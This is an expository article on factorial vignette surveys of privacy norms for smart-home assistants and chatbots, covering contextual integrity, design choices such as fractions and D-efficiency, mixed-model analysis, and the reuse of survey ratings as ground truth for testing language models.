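# Factorial vignette surveys of privacy norms for AI and smart-home assistants, and their use as ground truth

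## Privacy norms, information flows and the vignette method

In a factorial vignette survey, people rate short descriptions of invented situations, called vignettes or scenarios, whose details the researcher varies systematically. A detail that varies is a factor, and its possible values are its levels. In privacy research, the vignettes describe data going from one party to another, such as a smart speaker sending a recording to its manufacturer, and respondents rate how acceptable that is, usually on a five-point scale. If ratings drop when the recipient changes from "your doctor" to "your employer", the researcher can infer that the recipient matters to people, and roughly how much.

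Researchers have run such surveys about smart-home devices, voice assistants, chatbots and AI agents. People who test language models now reuse some of the published answers to check whether a model judges privacy the way people do. Because these tests treat survey opinions as correct answers, the exact survey questions and the theory of privacy behind them matter.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory of contextual integrity in 2004. It proposes that privacy holds when information flows fit the norms of the context they occur in. A privacy norm is a shared expectation about which flows are appropriate in a context, and a context is roughly a sphere of social life. *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020) gives health care, family, commerce and politics as examples, each with its own roles, purposes and values. Legal writers often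 list contextual integrity alongside two other conceptions of privacy, one based on access to information and one on control over it; *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical article, cites such a list.

On this view, neither secrecy nor informed consent is enough to secure privacy. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of voice devices with older adults, applies the point to the home. A connected device carries information from a personal setting into others with different expectations, and the user may not notice.

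To describe a flow fully, the theory requires five parameters. Take a voice assistant that sends its owner's sleeping habits to her doctor, with her consent:

- the sender, who passes the information on (the assistant);
- the recipient, who gets it (the doctor);
- the subject, whom it is about (the owner);
- the information type, also called the attribute (sleeping habits);
- the transmission principle, the condition or purpose under which the information moves (her consent).

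All five values come from the lists that Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) used to build a smart-home survey in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*. Most people would probably accept this flow, but changing just one value may make it less acceptable. If the recipient becomes her internet provider, the same facts reach a company that has no part in her care. If the information type becomes audio, the doctor, who has some reason to know how long she sleeps, can listen to her bedroom. If the transmission principle becomes "for advertising", the exchange serves a commercial purpose instead of a medical one. If the sender becomes a security camera, the device reporting on her sleep has been filming the bed. If the subject becomes an overnight guest, the owner's consent does little to justify the flow, because the guest never consented.

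Readers may not share all of these intuitions, and the survey is used to find out whether people in general do. The example shows why Martin and Nissenbaum hold that a question is ambiguous if it leaves out a parameter. Respondents fill in the missing parameter themselves, so two people who seem to disagree about sharing "health data" may have imagined different recipients.

The theory also has a second stage, which surveys mostly omit. A flow that breaks an established norm is only a presumed privacy violation until someone judges whether the norm or the new practice should prevail. Martin and Nissenbaum set that moral question aside and measure only what people believe the norms are. They asked respondents whether a situation was "OK", hoping to elicit a sense of what is expected and not just what each person would like, and they concede that the wording needs more work.

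### Why a direct question is not enough

The question "How worried are you about privacy?" specifies none of the five parameters. The answer may reflect a person's general mood, but nobody can infer from it whether a doctor should receive a sleep record.

Asking people directly about privacy has other problems. Martin and Shilton (2016), in *Putting mobile application privacy in context*, cite earlier research in which respondents overstated their concern when the questioner raised privacy openly. People also find it hard to say how much weight they give to the recipient of information relative to the purpose, since they rarely have to put this into words. In a vignette survey, they respond to a series of concrete cases, and the researcher infers the weights from the pattern of responses. Martin and Nissenbaum add that respondents find it harder to make themselves look conscientious when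 many details change at once. That argument is plausible, but the temptation remains, because people who have rated thirty vignettes about tracking know what the survey is about.

A pilot for the location study gives some evidence that general attitudes are less stable than judgements of specific cases. Martin and Nissenbaum asked 1,200 online workers general questions either before or after the vignettes. The average vignette rating was about −36 on a scale from −100 to +100 in both orders, but average trust in business was about −12 when the question came first and about −26 when it followed a few minutes of rating vignettes. The parallel is loose because the general question concerned trust rather than worry about privacy.

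Specific questions alone do not solve the problem, because details in real life come bundled. Suppose a survey contained only two vignettes, one in which a doctor receives data with consent and one in which an advertiser receives it without, and suppose the average ratings were 4.5 and 1.0. The gap of 3.5 points could be due to the recipient, to the consent or to any mixture of the two. The remedy is to cross the factors, so that each recipient appears with and without consent (the numbers are invented):

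| Recipient | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Advertiser | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The two effects can now be measured separately. Replacing the doctor with the advertiser lowers the rating by 2.0 points in either column, and removing consent lowers it by 1.5 points in either row. Together they make up the 3.5-point drop in the first survey, where the two effects could not be separated.

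The crossed design can also reveal interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. If the advertiser had scored 1.0 even with consent, consent would raise the score by 1.5 points for a doctor but not at all for an advertiser. Under contextual integrity, interactions should be common, since the same condition can mean different things for different recipients. Interactions are also why Martin and Nissenbaum object to laws and court decisions that depend on one factor alone, such as who collected the data.

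With eight recipients, a dozen conditions and several types of information, no respondent can rate every combination, so the software draws the level of each factor at random for each vignette. Over many ratings, the doctor appears with about the same mix of conditions and information types as the advertiser does. A difference between their average ratings therefore reflects the recipient rather than the other factors. Martin and Shilton describe this as holding the correlations between factors at zero.

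The vignette method does not suit every question about privacy. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) concerns how many innocent travellers a screening system may flag before the public finds it unacceptable. A five-point scale is too coarse to distinguish between similar numbers, and a conventional vignette does little to show respondents the trade-off each number represents.

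### From sociology to privacy research

The factorial vignette method is older than the privacy theory it is now used with. The American sociologist Peter Rossi developed factorial surveys to study social judgements, such as how people rank a household's standing from its members' jobs and schooling. Martin and Shilton trace their method to a 1982 work by Rossi and Steven Nock. People make privacy judgements in much the same way, weighing several facts together, and often cannot explain how they did it.

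Martin and Shilton applied the method to phone apps in four survey rounds between May 2013 and February 2014, with 1,915 respondents and 77,480 rated vignettes. In one sample vignette, the respondent updates a to-do list in a scheduling app, and the app store company collects the phone's contact list and later uses it to show advertisements to the respondent's friends. General privacy preferences were of limited use for predicting how people rated specific scenarios.

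Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) studied that conflict between general and specific questions in *Measuring Privacy*. They argued that privacy polls had asked ambiguous questions. This was a reply to a familiar argument against regulation, which holds that people cannot care very much about privacy because they tell pollsters they care deeply and then give their data away for small rewards. Martin and Nissenbaum repeated key parts of two influential kinds of survey. One has people rate how "sensitive" various types of information are, and the other, due to Alan Westin, sorts people into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. They also ran a factorial vignette survey, which varied the recipient and the use of the data and had 569 respondents judge how well various flows met their privacy expectations.

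Neither older measure predicted the ratings well. Whether a flow of "sensitive" information met expectations depended heavily on who received it and for what purpose. Westin's categories mattered little compared with those details. Even the "unconcerned" rated the vignettes, on average, as failing their expectations, and people in all the categories largely agreed on what counts as a violation. If people who profess different levels of concern still condemn the same flows, later work can treat an average rating as reflecting a shared norm, rather than a midpoint between Westin's groups.

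The vignettes nonetheless left out details that the theory requires. Their sentence frame describes an actor collecting a type of information for some use, but omits who provides the information and whether the subject agreed. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later reused this frame. In the later location study, Martin and Nissenbaum acknowledge simplifications of this kind and attribute them to limited resources, time and the requirements of statistical analysis.

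Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms*, came closer to specifying all five parameters. The team, which included Nissenbaum, chose education, where the main American privacy statute dates from 1974 and its drafters could not have foreseen online services. They wrote a question template with a gap for each parameter and generated more than 1,400 questions from it. One question was whether a professor may share a student's attendance record with the department chair if the student is performing poorly. About 450 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered yes, no or "doesn't make sense". The third option was for cases where the sender would not have the information, the recipient would already have it, or the question was too ambiguous to answer.

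Yan Shvartzshnaider's blog post of the same title explains how the team got from answers to norms. For each flow they computed an approval score:

approval score = number of respondents who approve ÷ number of all responses to that question

A flow counts as approved when its score passes a threshold, such as a simple majority or two thirds. Workers strongly approved of a professor giving a graduate school a student's attendance record with the student's permission. They strongly opposed a teaching assistant telling classmates the grades of a student who was doing poorly. The choice of threshold matters for flows between these extremes, since one with 60 per cent approval is a norm under a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. Under the definition as given, a "doesn't make sense" answer lowers the score as much as a "no" does.

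The team measured how often each worker disagreed with the community's verdict, and found that total disagreement was lowest with thresholds between 40 and 60 per cent. They then translated the extracted norms into formal logic and used a theorem prover to look for contradictions, such as an approved flow that a disapproved one would block. This check covers only the norms extracted from the workers' combined answers, so it doesn't show whether any individual worker answered consistently.

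### What "ground truth" means here

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers, called labels, that a tester treats as correct when scoring an automated judgement. For many tasks, the label records a fact that someone can check, such as whether an X-ray patient turned out to have a fracture. But when an AI agent has to decide whether to give a restaurant its user's phone number, the tester needs a label of "appropriate" or "inappropriate", which no instrument can supply. Testers have based such labels on statutes, instructions written for the task and the researchers' own opinions. They can also use answers from survey respondents. Vignette surveys are convenient for this because each scenario is already split into named parameters and paired with a human judgement.

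In an early use of vignettes to test language models, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) took 98 vignettes from Martin and Nissenbaum's design. They collected new ratings from five workers per vignette and averaged them. Across these vignettes and a simpler set of sensitivity questions, the new ratings had an average correlation of 0.85 with the original study's. This is evidence that the two groups ranked the items in a similar order, but it doesn't show whether they were equally strict, because the correlation would be the same if one group had rated every item a point lower.

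Other researchers test systems against existing survey answers instead of collecting new ratings. The education survey's individual responses, questions and parameters are public in privaci.info's *HCOMP Dataset*. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) used them, along with answers from a voice-assistant survey, in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*. They showed a system 60 of a person's past answers and held back 10 more as the ground truth. Each label is therefore one person's answer, which may well differ from the majority's. Although most people would give the restaurant their number, an agent working for someone who never does so should not share it.

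Researchers reuse old answers largely for practical reasons. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) call controlled user studies the gold standard but note that they are slow, expensive and tiring for participants. Artificial respondents generated by a language model would be cheaper but could lose the complexity of how real people decide. Flemings and Annavaram therefore assembled the recorded answers of 1,000 people from five published studies, all under licences that permit reuse. Suitable studies were hard to find because many research teams do not release their data, so the ground truth depends partly on which teams do.

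This does not make the label a norm. In *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024) use the averaged 2023 ratings as ground truth, but warn that crowd answers and statutes are stand-ins that may not reflect a society's norms. Shvartzshnaider had led the education survey and helped to build the method.

The practice has since spread beyond vignettes. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) test whether the shared memory of a group of AI agents leaks private facts from one user to another. They use individual answers to a 2014 Pew Research Center survey to decide which facts are private, so a category of information can be private for one simulated user and open for another. These labels reflect differences between people, but they apply to types of information without specifying the recipient or the purpose, the two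 details that mattered greatly in Martin and Nissenbaum's 2016 study.

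## Building the scenarios and dividing them among respondents

Whether a survey can supply a label for one particular scenario depends largely on choices that researchers make before they recruit anyone: which details to vary, which combinations to show and how many people should rate each one. Take a small invented survey about a voice assistant in the home. The sender is always the assistant and the subject is always its owner, while three factors vary:

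- the recipient: your partner, your doctor, the assistant's manufacturer or an advertising company;
- the data type: your sleeping hours, recordings of your voice or your shopping history;
- the condition: none stated, "if you have given consent" or "if the data is anonymous".

Apthorpe and colleagues took their levels from research papers and press coverage of smart-home devices, and mostly avoided brand names so that opinions about particular companies would not affect the answers. In *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, Abdi, Zhan and colleagues (2021) started from the categories in which Amazon and Google list add-on services for their voice assistants. They then had 23 people rate the sensitivity of the 15 data types they had picked, to check that the list ranged from harmless (weather updates, 1.8 out of 5) to sensitive (home surveillance, 4.4).

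Without the level "none stated", a researcher could learn that people prefer consent to anonymity, but not whether either improves on having no safeguard. Abdi and colleagues added such a level, "no condition", only after their first pilot.

### From template to vignette universe

The researcher next writes a template with a gap for each factor: "Your voice assistant shares [data type] with [recipient] [condition]. How acceptable is this?" One completed vignette is "Your voice assistant shares your sleeping hours with your doctor if you have given consent." The set of all possible vignettes is called the vignette universe, and here it has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 members.

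The number of possible vignettes grows quickly because each new factor multiplies the total. Adding a purpose factor with eight levels would turn 36 vignettes into 288. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors: who receives a user's ChatGPT conversations (7 levels), where the recipient is based (3), the purpose (8), which conversations the recipient gets (5), whether the user knew or consented (3), whether the conversations are anonymous (2) and whether identifying details have been removed (2). Together these give 10,080 possible vignettes.

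Every extra factor also gives the respondent more to keep in mind. Dülmer (2022) repeats the advice of Katrin Auspurg and Thomas Hinz, who wrote a 2015 textbook on the method, to use no more than seven factors, give or take two, with two or three levels each. The chatbot survey stays within the limit on factors but exceeds the limit on levels. Martin and Shilton found that they had too many factors for robust results in a single survey of phone apps, so they ran one survey on targeted advertising and another on tracking.

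A template can also tie two details together by accident. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, describe a survey that asked Austrians what the employees in invented job profiles ought to earn. The researchers used nine surnames and attached each one to a single occupation, so every architect was named Lang. They realised only after the fieldwork that they could not separate respondents' associations with a surname from their associations with the occupation. They believe the surnames had a negligible effect, but they cannot test this with their data.

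### Combinations that make no sense

Combining every level of each factor with every level of the others produces some odd vignettes. In the home-assistant survey, there is little point in sending anonymous data to your partner, who knows whose it is, or to your doctor, who could not use it to treat you. Deleting these two pairings removes six vignettes, one per data type for each of the two recipients, and leaves 30. Software can do this if the researcher sets the probability that two chosen levels appear together to zero, which Stefanelli calls restricted randomisation in *Intro to Conjoint Experiments*.

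Apthorpe and colleagues had 8 senders, 8 recipients, 9 data types and 13 conditions, which make 7,488 combinations. They kept 3,840 and dropped the rest, including every vignette in which a refrigerator reports its owner's heart rate. Tran and colleagues drew the level of each factor without restriction, so a quarter of their possible vignettes describe conversations as anonymised and then state that identifying information was left in, which many readers would take for a contradiction. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009) report in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design* that implausible combinations lead respondents to weigh fewer of the details.

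Deletion has a cost too. In the full set of 36, each condition appears equally often with each recipient. After the deletion, anonymous data goes only to companies. Suppose that people trust companies less, and that anonymity raises the rating of any flow by half a point (the numbers are invented):

| Recipient | No condition | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 4.0 | deleted |
| Doctor | 4.0 | deleted |
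| Manufacturer | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Advertiser | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.0 |

Anonymity makes sharing more acceptable in every case that people rated, yet the average rating is slightly lower with anonymity than without it. This happens because the effect of the condition is confounded, or mixed, with the effect of the recipient. Comparing only the two companies gives the correct effect of half a point, but the data can't show how anonymity would change the ratings for a partner or a doctor. The smart-home survey has the same weakness on a larger scale, because the average ratings for the refrigerator and the fitness tracker cover different mixes of data types. The gap between them is therefore not purely a judgement about the devices.

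### Fielding everything, a random draw or a fraction

A researcher with 36 vignettes can field them all, but one with thousands usually has to select a subset, and she most needs to keep the factors orthogonal. Factors are orthogonal when their levels are uncorrelated across the vignettes, so knowing a vignette's recipient doesn't help predict its condition. Kleinewiese (2021), in *New Methodical Findings on D-Efficient Factorial Survey Designs*, notes that a complete universe is always orthogonal. It is also balanced, meaning each level of a factor appears equally often. In the home-assistant universe, every recipient appears nine times, three times under each condition.

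The simplest way to select vignettes is at random. Martin and Shilton's software drew 40 afresh for each respondent, and the chatbot survey drew 30. Fresh draws cover more of the vignette universe and keep the factors almost uncorrelated over thousands of ratings. If the researcher instead draws one small sample and shows it to everyone, chance correlations between factors can be large. Kleinewiese, drawing on Jasso's *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments* (2006), still recommends shared sets for studying how people differ over the same vignettes.

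The alternative is a fraction, a subset that the researcher picks by calculation to keep the universe's useful properties. Classical fractions are exactly orthogonal, but often none has a practical size. Dülmer (2015) gives designs whose factors have 2, 3 and 5 levels as the typical problem case. The home-assistant survey has the same problem with factors of 4, 3 and 3 levels. For every pair of levels to appear equally often, the number of vignettes must be divisible by 12 (four recipients times three data types) and by 9 (three data types times three conditions). The smallest such number is 36, which is the whole universe.

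D-efficient designs get round this by tolerating small departures from balance and orthogonality. A computer searches for a subset with a high score on this measure:

D-efficiency = 100 × (1/n) × |X′X|^(1/p)

Here n is the number of vignettes in the subset and p is the number of quantities to estimate, including a baseline. X is a table that codes each vignette's levels as numbers, with one row per vignette, and |X′X| is the determinant of the product of X's transpose and X. With suitable coding, the score reaches 100 when the subset is perfectly balanced and orthogonal.

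In the earlier grid of doctor or advertiser, with or without consent, a set containing each of the four vignettes once scores 100 if each level is coded as +1 or −1. If the researcher replaces the advertiser-with-consent vignette with a second copy of the doctor-with-consent one, consent appears only with the doctor, and the score falls to 79. She would then need about a quarter more ratings to reach the same precision as with the full set. Auspurg and Hinz, whom Kleinewiese cites on this point, consider a score above 90 sufficient.

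Even a perfect score gives no protection against interactions. If the home-assistant survey drops the partner, the universe shrinks to 27 vignettes, and a fraction of nine exists with a D-efficiency of 100. Each cell of this table shows the condition under which that recipient gets that data:

| Recipient | Sleeping hours | Voice recordings | Shopping history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | consent | none stated | anonymous |
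| Manufacturer | anonymous | consent | none stated |
| Advertiser | none stated | anonymous | consent |

Every pair of levels appears exactly once, but consent appears only in vignettes where the recipient has an obvious use for the data: sleeping hours for the doctor, recordings for the company whose software has to understand them, and purchases for the advertiser. Suppose respondents rate those fitting pairs 1.5 points higher than the others and are indifferent to consent. The three consent vignettes will still average 1.5 points more than the rest, and the researcher will conclude that consent matters a great deal. The effect of consent is aliased with the interaction between recipient and data type. No analysis can separate the two, because nobody rated the vignettes that would distinguish them.

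This is a serious risk for privacy surveys because contextual integrity gives reason to expect such interactions. Selecting vignettes at random does not remove it. Atzmüller and Steiner (2010), in *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research*, warn that random subsets confound effects haphazardly and depend heavily on the assumption that there are no interactions, whereas a planned design lets the researcher choose which effects to confound. The warning applies most strongly to small subsets. Drawing a new subset for each of hundreds of respondents makes accidental confounding much less likely.

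Methodologists grade fractions by their resolution. The nine-vignette table has resolution III, which means that single-factor effects are separate from one another but may be mixed with two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, single-factor effects are not mixed with two-factor interactions, but some of those interactions are still mixed with each other. At resolution V, the researcher can estimate every single-factor effect and every two-factor interaction separately.

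Kleinewiese found that for a universe of 256 vignettes, made from four factors with four levels each, a resolution III design needed only 16 vignettes, but a resolution V design needed 128, or half the universe. She also found that some designs that standard software had built as resolution IV were not actually resolution IV, because they aliased interactions with single-factor effects. She recommends using resolution V where possible, and otherwise publishing a list of which effects are aliased with each other.

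### Who rates which vignettes

Researchers usually divide the vignettes into sets, or decks, and give each respondent one deck. The division determines which comparisons are within one person's answers and which are between people.

The 36 home-assistant vignettes could be divided into three sets of twelve, one for each data type, with each respondent rating one set. A respondent given the sleeping-hours set would see that data going to every recipient under every condition, but would see no vignettes about voice recordings. Recipient and condition would be within-person factors, and data type a between-person factor. In within-person comparisons, a respondent's general strictness cancels out, so someone who rates everything a point lower than her neighbour still shows the same gap between doctor and advertiser. Strictness does not cancel out when comparing data types, so if the sleeping-hours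 group happens to include a larger share of strict respondents, sharing sleeping hours will look more objectionable than it is. Random assignment keeps such imbalances small when the groups are large.

Apthorpe and colleagues divided their survey this way, into 48 sets that each had a single sender and a single data type. One respondent might answer only about a sleep monitor that sends out audio of its owner. Every respondent rated all the recipients and conditions, and the team ran its significance tests on those two factors.

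A between-person factor can be useful because respondents do not notice it. In the Austrian pay survey, each respondent saw only male or only female employees. Steiner and colleagues reasoned that most respondents who saw both would guess the purpose and give the same pay to each. A respondent who sees the same flow with and without consent can guess the purpose just as easily. However, varying a factor between respondents reduces statistical power. The pay researchers estimated from simulations that they needed 1,300 respondents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3 per cent pay gap, but they could afford only 1,000. They made up the difference partly by having respondents fill in a card about their own job and use their own fair pay as a reference point, which reduced the random variation in the answers.

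Sets can also mix all the factors. The 36 vignettes divide into three sets of twelve, and in each set every recipient appears once with each data type and once under each condition. The conditions rotate from set to set, so the three sets together include all 36 vignettes. Each set is imperfectly balanced because some pairs of data type and condition occur twice and others once.

Steiner and colleagues divided their 162 vignettes more cleanly, first by gender into two groups of 81, then each group into nine sets of nine. They aimed to confound only some interactions of three or more factors with differences between sets, and no single-factor effects or two-factor interactions. Such differences can arise because respondents judge each vignette against the others in its set, so a mildly intrusive flow may look harmless among eight outrageous ones.

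Nine vignettes per respondent is few for a privacy survey. Martin and Shilton gave each respondent 40, checked for fatigue, and found no sign of it in the ratings of the last few. Respondents needed one or two vignettes to get used to the task, but excluding those did not change the results.

### The response scale and the pilot

The smart-home and voice-assistant surveys both used a five-point scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". Martin and Shilton used a slider from −100 to 100. Tran and colleagues asked separately whether the use of data in each vignette was appropriate and whether it would concern the respondent. A slider can record smaller differences than a five-point scale, but anyone who later wants a yes-or-no label must still choose a cutoff.

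In *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020) tested answer scales and vignette order by having 408 university students rate 20 vignettes each. Open scales, on which respondents write a number of their own choosing, led to more missing answers and other measurement problems than rating scales. Showing the most extreme vignettes first, so that respondents would know the range in advance, made little difference compared with a random order. Sauer and colleagues therefore recommend rating scales and random order, though students may cope with unfamiliar formats better than most people.

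Pilots mostly reveal comprehension problems. Apthorpe and colleagues paid five people to record their screens and comment aloud while they took the survey, then reworded the questions that had confused them. After pilots with 20 and 50 people, Abdi and colleagues rephrased scenarios, reduced the number each person would rate, and added the word "actions", Google's name for what Amazon calls "skills". A pilot can also show how much ratings vary, which researchers need to know to calculate the sample size. The pay survey's two pilots, with 34 and 49 people, also served this purpose.

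### How many answers each scenario gets

With a fixed budget, a researcher can test many scenarios and get few answers to each, or test few scenarios and get many answers to each. The three surveys of home devices and chatbots made very different choices.

Apthorpe and colleagues gathered an average of 37 answers to each of 3,840 flows, for $2,800 and in less than six hours. Abdi and colleagues wrote 120 scenarios, eight for each of their 15 data types, and gave each respondent 24. They report a mean of 411 answers per scenario, which seems too high for the 1,738 people they analysed, since 1,738 × 24 ÷ 120 is about 348. Each scenario is a small grid, so the survey covered many more than 120 flows. In one scenario, respondents rated sharing their frequently played music with each of ten kinds of people, from their partner to visitors. In another, they rated giving their home address to a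 ride-hailing service under each of six conditions. Counting each row as a separate flow gives about 825 flows, and the survey's 292,478 ratings average about 355 per flow.

| Survey | Flows | Ratings | Ratings per flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, 2018 | 3,840 | about 140,000 | about 37 |
| Voice assistants, 2021 | about 825 | 292,478 | about 355 |
| Chatbots, 2025 | 10,080 possible | 9,000 | 0.9 |

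Auspurg and Hinz advise having at least five respondents rate each vignette, because a single respondent's rating of a flow can't be separated from that respondent's own leanings. Mireshghallah and colleagues' test of language models just meets that minimum, with five workers per vignette. A label needs more ratings unless opinion is very lopsided. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who rate a flow accept it. With 37 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 44 to 76 per cent, so most of the wider population could either accept or reject the flow. With 355 answers, it runs from 55 to 65 per cent. The voice-assistant survey can therefore support a label for nearly every flow it covers, while the smart-home survey can do so only where respondents clearly lean one way. These intervals account only for chance in who answered, not for differences between online workers and the public.

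Adding respondents does not fill gaps in the scenarios a survey covers. Abdi and colleagues asked about conditions such as anonymity only for companies and law enforcement, and only in scenarios that stated a purpose. A tester therefore cannot use their results to determine whether a housemate may see a shopping history if the owner is notified.

The chatbot survey collected too few ratings to label individual scenarios. Its 300 respondents each judged 30 of the 10,080 vignettes. If each respondent's vignettes were drawn at random, about four in ten of the 10,080 would have no ratings, and only around two dozen would reach the minimum of five.

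That is acceptable in a survey meant to estimate the effects of factors. Each of the seven recipients appears in roughly 1,300 judgements, and each of the three locations in about 3,000. Tran and colleagues could therefore estimate the difference between two recipients with a standard error of about one point on a 100-point scale. They could also add up the estimated effects to predict a rating for any of the 10,080 vignettes, but the prediction would be wrong wherever the factors interact in ways their statistical model leaves out. A tester who used these predictions as labels would be comparing a language model's answers with a statistical model's output, in many cases for vignettes that no respondent saw.

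If the same 9,000 judgements were spread over the 36 home-assistant vignettes, each vignette would get 250, enough to label most of them. But researchers would not learn whether it matters that the recipient is in China or that the purpose is research.

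## Turning ratings into estimates of norms

The simplest way to summarise a vignette survey is to average the ratings in each cell. A cell is one combination of levels, such as a doctor who receives data with consent:

cell mean = sum of the ratings in the cell ÷ number of ratings in the cell

Apthorpe and colleagues scored answers from −2 ("completely unacceptable") to 2 ("completely acceptable"). They averaged the scores for each pairing of recipient and condition, and for each pairing of device and data type. They displayed the averages as a heatmap, a grid in which colour represents the score, which makes exceptions easy to spot. For instance, the owner's eating habits scored −0.35 when a refrigerator sent them and between −0.73 and −0.53 when any other device did.

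An average says nothing about disagreement. Five ratings of 3 have the same mean as the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, but in the second group two people in five object strongly. Cell means can also mislead when different people rate different cells. In this invented example, four people rate the sharing of their shopping history, and each of them sees only two of the three recipients:

| Respondent | Doctor | Manufacturer | Advertiser |
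|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | |
| Ben | 3 | | 1 |
| Cem | | 4 | 3 |
| Dee | | 4 | 3 |
| Cell mean | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Sharing with the doctor has a lower mean acceptability rating than sharing with the manufacturer because only Ana and Ben rated the doctor flow, and they are strict about everything. Ana, the only person who rated both flows, found sharing with the doctor more acceptable.

### The mixed model

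A mixed model deals with this by giving each respondent a personal offset:

rating = intercept + sum of level effects + respondent's offset + error

In symbols, yᵢⱼ = β₀ + Σβₖxᵢₖ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ, where:

- yᵢⱼ is the rating that respondent j gives to vignette i;
- β₀, the intercept, is the predicted rating from an average respondent when every factor is at its baseline level, which the researcher chooses;
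- xᵢₖ is 1 if vignette i contains level k and 0 if it does not;
- βₖ is the effect of level k, meaning how much it raises or lowers the rating compared with the baseline;
- uⱼ is the offset, or how far above or below the average respondent j tends to rate everything;
- eᵢⱼ is the error, which covers whatever is left.

With the doctor as the baseline, the intercept is 4, the effect of the manufacturer is −1, and the effect of the advertiser is −2. Ana and Ben have offsets of −1, and Cem and Dee have offsets of +1. These values reproduce all eight ratings exactly and put the doctor back in first place. Ana's rating of 2 for the manufacturer is 4 − 1 − 1, so the flow and her offset each account for half of the drop from 4. If someone with an offset of zero rated the advertiser 2, the whole drop would come from the flow. Separating these cases requires other ratings from the same people.

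The model is called mixed because it treats the level effects as fixed quantities and the offsets as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. As a result, it estimates a respondent's strictness as less extreme than their ratings alone would suggest. *Statistical modelling of vignette data in psychology* (Baguley, Dunham and Steer, 2022) describes how such models pull each estimate towards the average, most strongly where there is little data. Suppose differences in strictness account for 40 per cent of the variance that the level effects leave unexplained. A respondent whose ratings average one point below the model's predictions would then get an offset of −0.57 after two ratings and −0.95 after thirty.

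The choice of model can change the conclusions. Hox, Kreft and Hermkens (1990), in *Factorial Surveys; Multilevel by Design*, used three methods to analyse the fair incomes that 107 Dutch respondents had each named for 16 invented households. In an ordinary regression, which ignored who had given which rating, respondents' own household size and income affected the amounts they named but not how they weighed the details of a vignette. When the researchers fitted a separate regression for each person and compared the results, respondents' characteristics did not affect the general level of their answers, but people with higher incomes gave more weight to education. The third analysis, a mixed model, kept the effect of household size from the first and the link between income and education from the second.

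### The intraclass correlation

The mixed model also gives an estimate of how much people differ in general strictness. This is the intraclass correlation:

ρ = variance of the offsets ÷ (variance of the offsets + variance of the errors)

If ρ is 0, all respondents are equally strict. If it is 0.4, differences in strictness account for 40 per cent of the variance that the level effects leave unexplained. In a second analysis of the income data, Hox and colleagues estimated a variance of 184,394 for the offsets and 469,843 for the errors, which gives a ρ of 0.28.

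Researchers often calculate ρ from a null model, which contains no level effects. *Employee cooperative behavior in organizations*, a factorial survey with 14,328 ratings from 2,388 employees, starts this way. In a null model, differences between the vignettes count as error, so ρ depends partly on which vignettes the researcher chose. If she adds a few outrageous flows, the ratings will vary more between vignettes, and ρ will fall even if respondents differ in strictness as much as before.

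A low ρ is also weak evidence of a shared norm. If one person rates the doctor 5 and the advertiser 1, and another does the opposite, they disagree completely, but both average 3, so neither has an offset.

### How certain the estimates are

Thirty ratings from one person contain less information than one rating each from thirty people. For an overall average, the loss depends on ρ and on m, the number of ratings per person:

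design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ were 0.28 in the chatbot survey, as in the income study, its 30 ratings per person would give a design effect of about 9.1. The overall average of its 9,000 ratings would then be about as precise as an average of 990 independent ratings. Baguley and colleagues cite Wallander's 2009 review of 106 factorial surveys in sociology journals, which found that researchers neither discussed nor addressed the dependence among each person's ratings in nearly half of the surveys where it was an issue.

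The penalty applies to overall averages and to comparisons between groups of people, such as older and younger respondents. It does not apply in the same way to the effect of a factor that varies within each person's set of vignettes, because comparing a person's ratings with each other cancels out that person's offset. Ignoring the offsets can even make such an effect look less certain than it is. But if people differ in how much weight they give the factor, its estimated average effect depends on which people answered, and collecting more ratings from the same people does not remove that dependence.

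Cluster-robust standard errors allow for this dependence without requiring the researcher to specify its form. For an ordinary regression, the formula for the variance of the estimates is:

V = (X′X)⁻¹ × [Σⱼ X′ⱼêⱼê′ⱼXⱼ] × (X′X)⁻¹

X is the table of coded vignettes with one row per rating, Xⱼ is the part for respondent j, and êⱼ is the list of that respondent's residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted ratings. The sum in the middle groups the residuals by person, so if someone's ratings are all above or all below the predictions, the formula does not count them as independent evidence. When everyone rates the same two flows, this amounts to dividing the standard deviation of each person's difference between the two ratings by the square root of the number of people.

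Tran and colleagues combined the two approaches. They fitted a mixed model with a respondent offset and, because the residuals violated one of its assumptions, also calculated cluster-robust errors. They fitted separate models to the ratings of appropriateness and concern. Schmidt-Catran points out in *Factorial Surveys with Multiple Ratings per Vignette* that two ratings of the same vignette are a further source of dependence. Finding that the same factor matters in both models is therefore less reassuring than finding it in two separate surveys.

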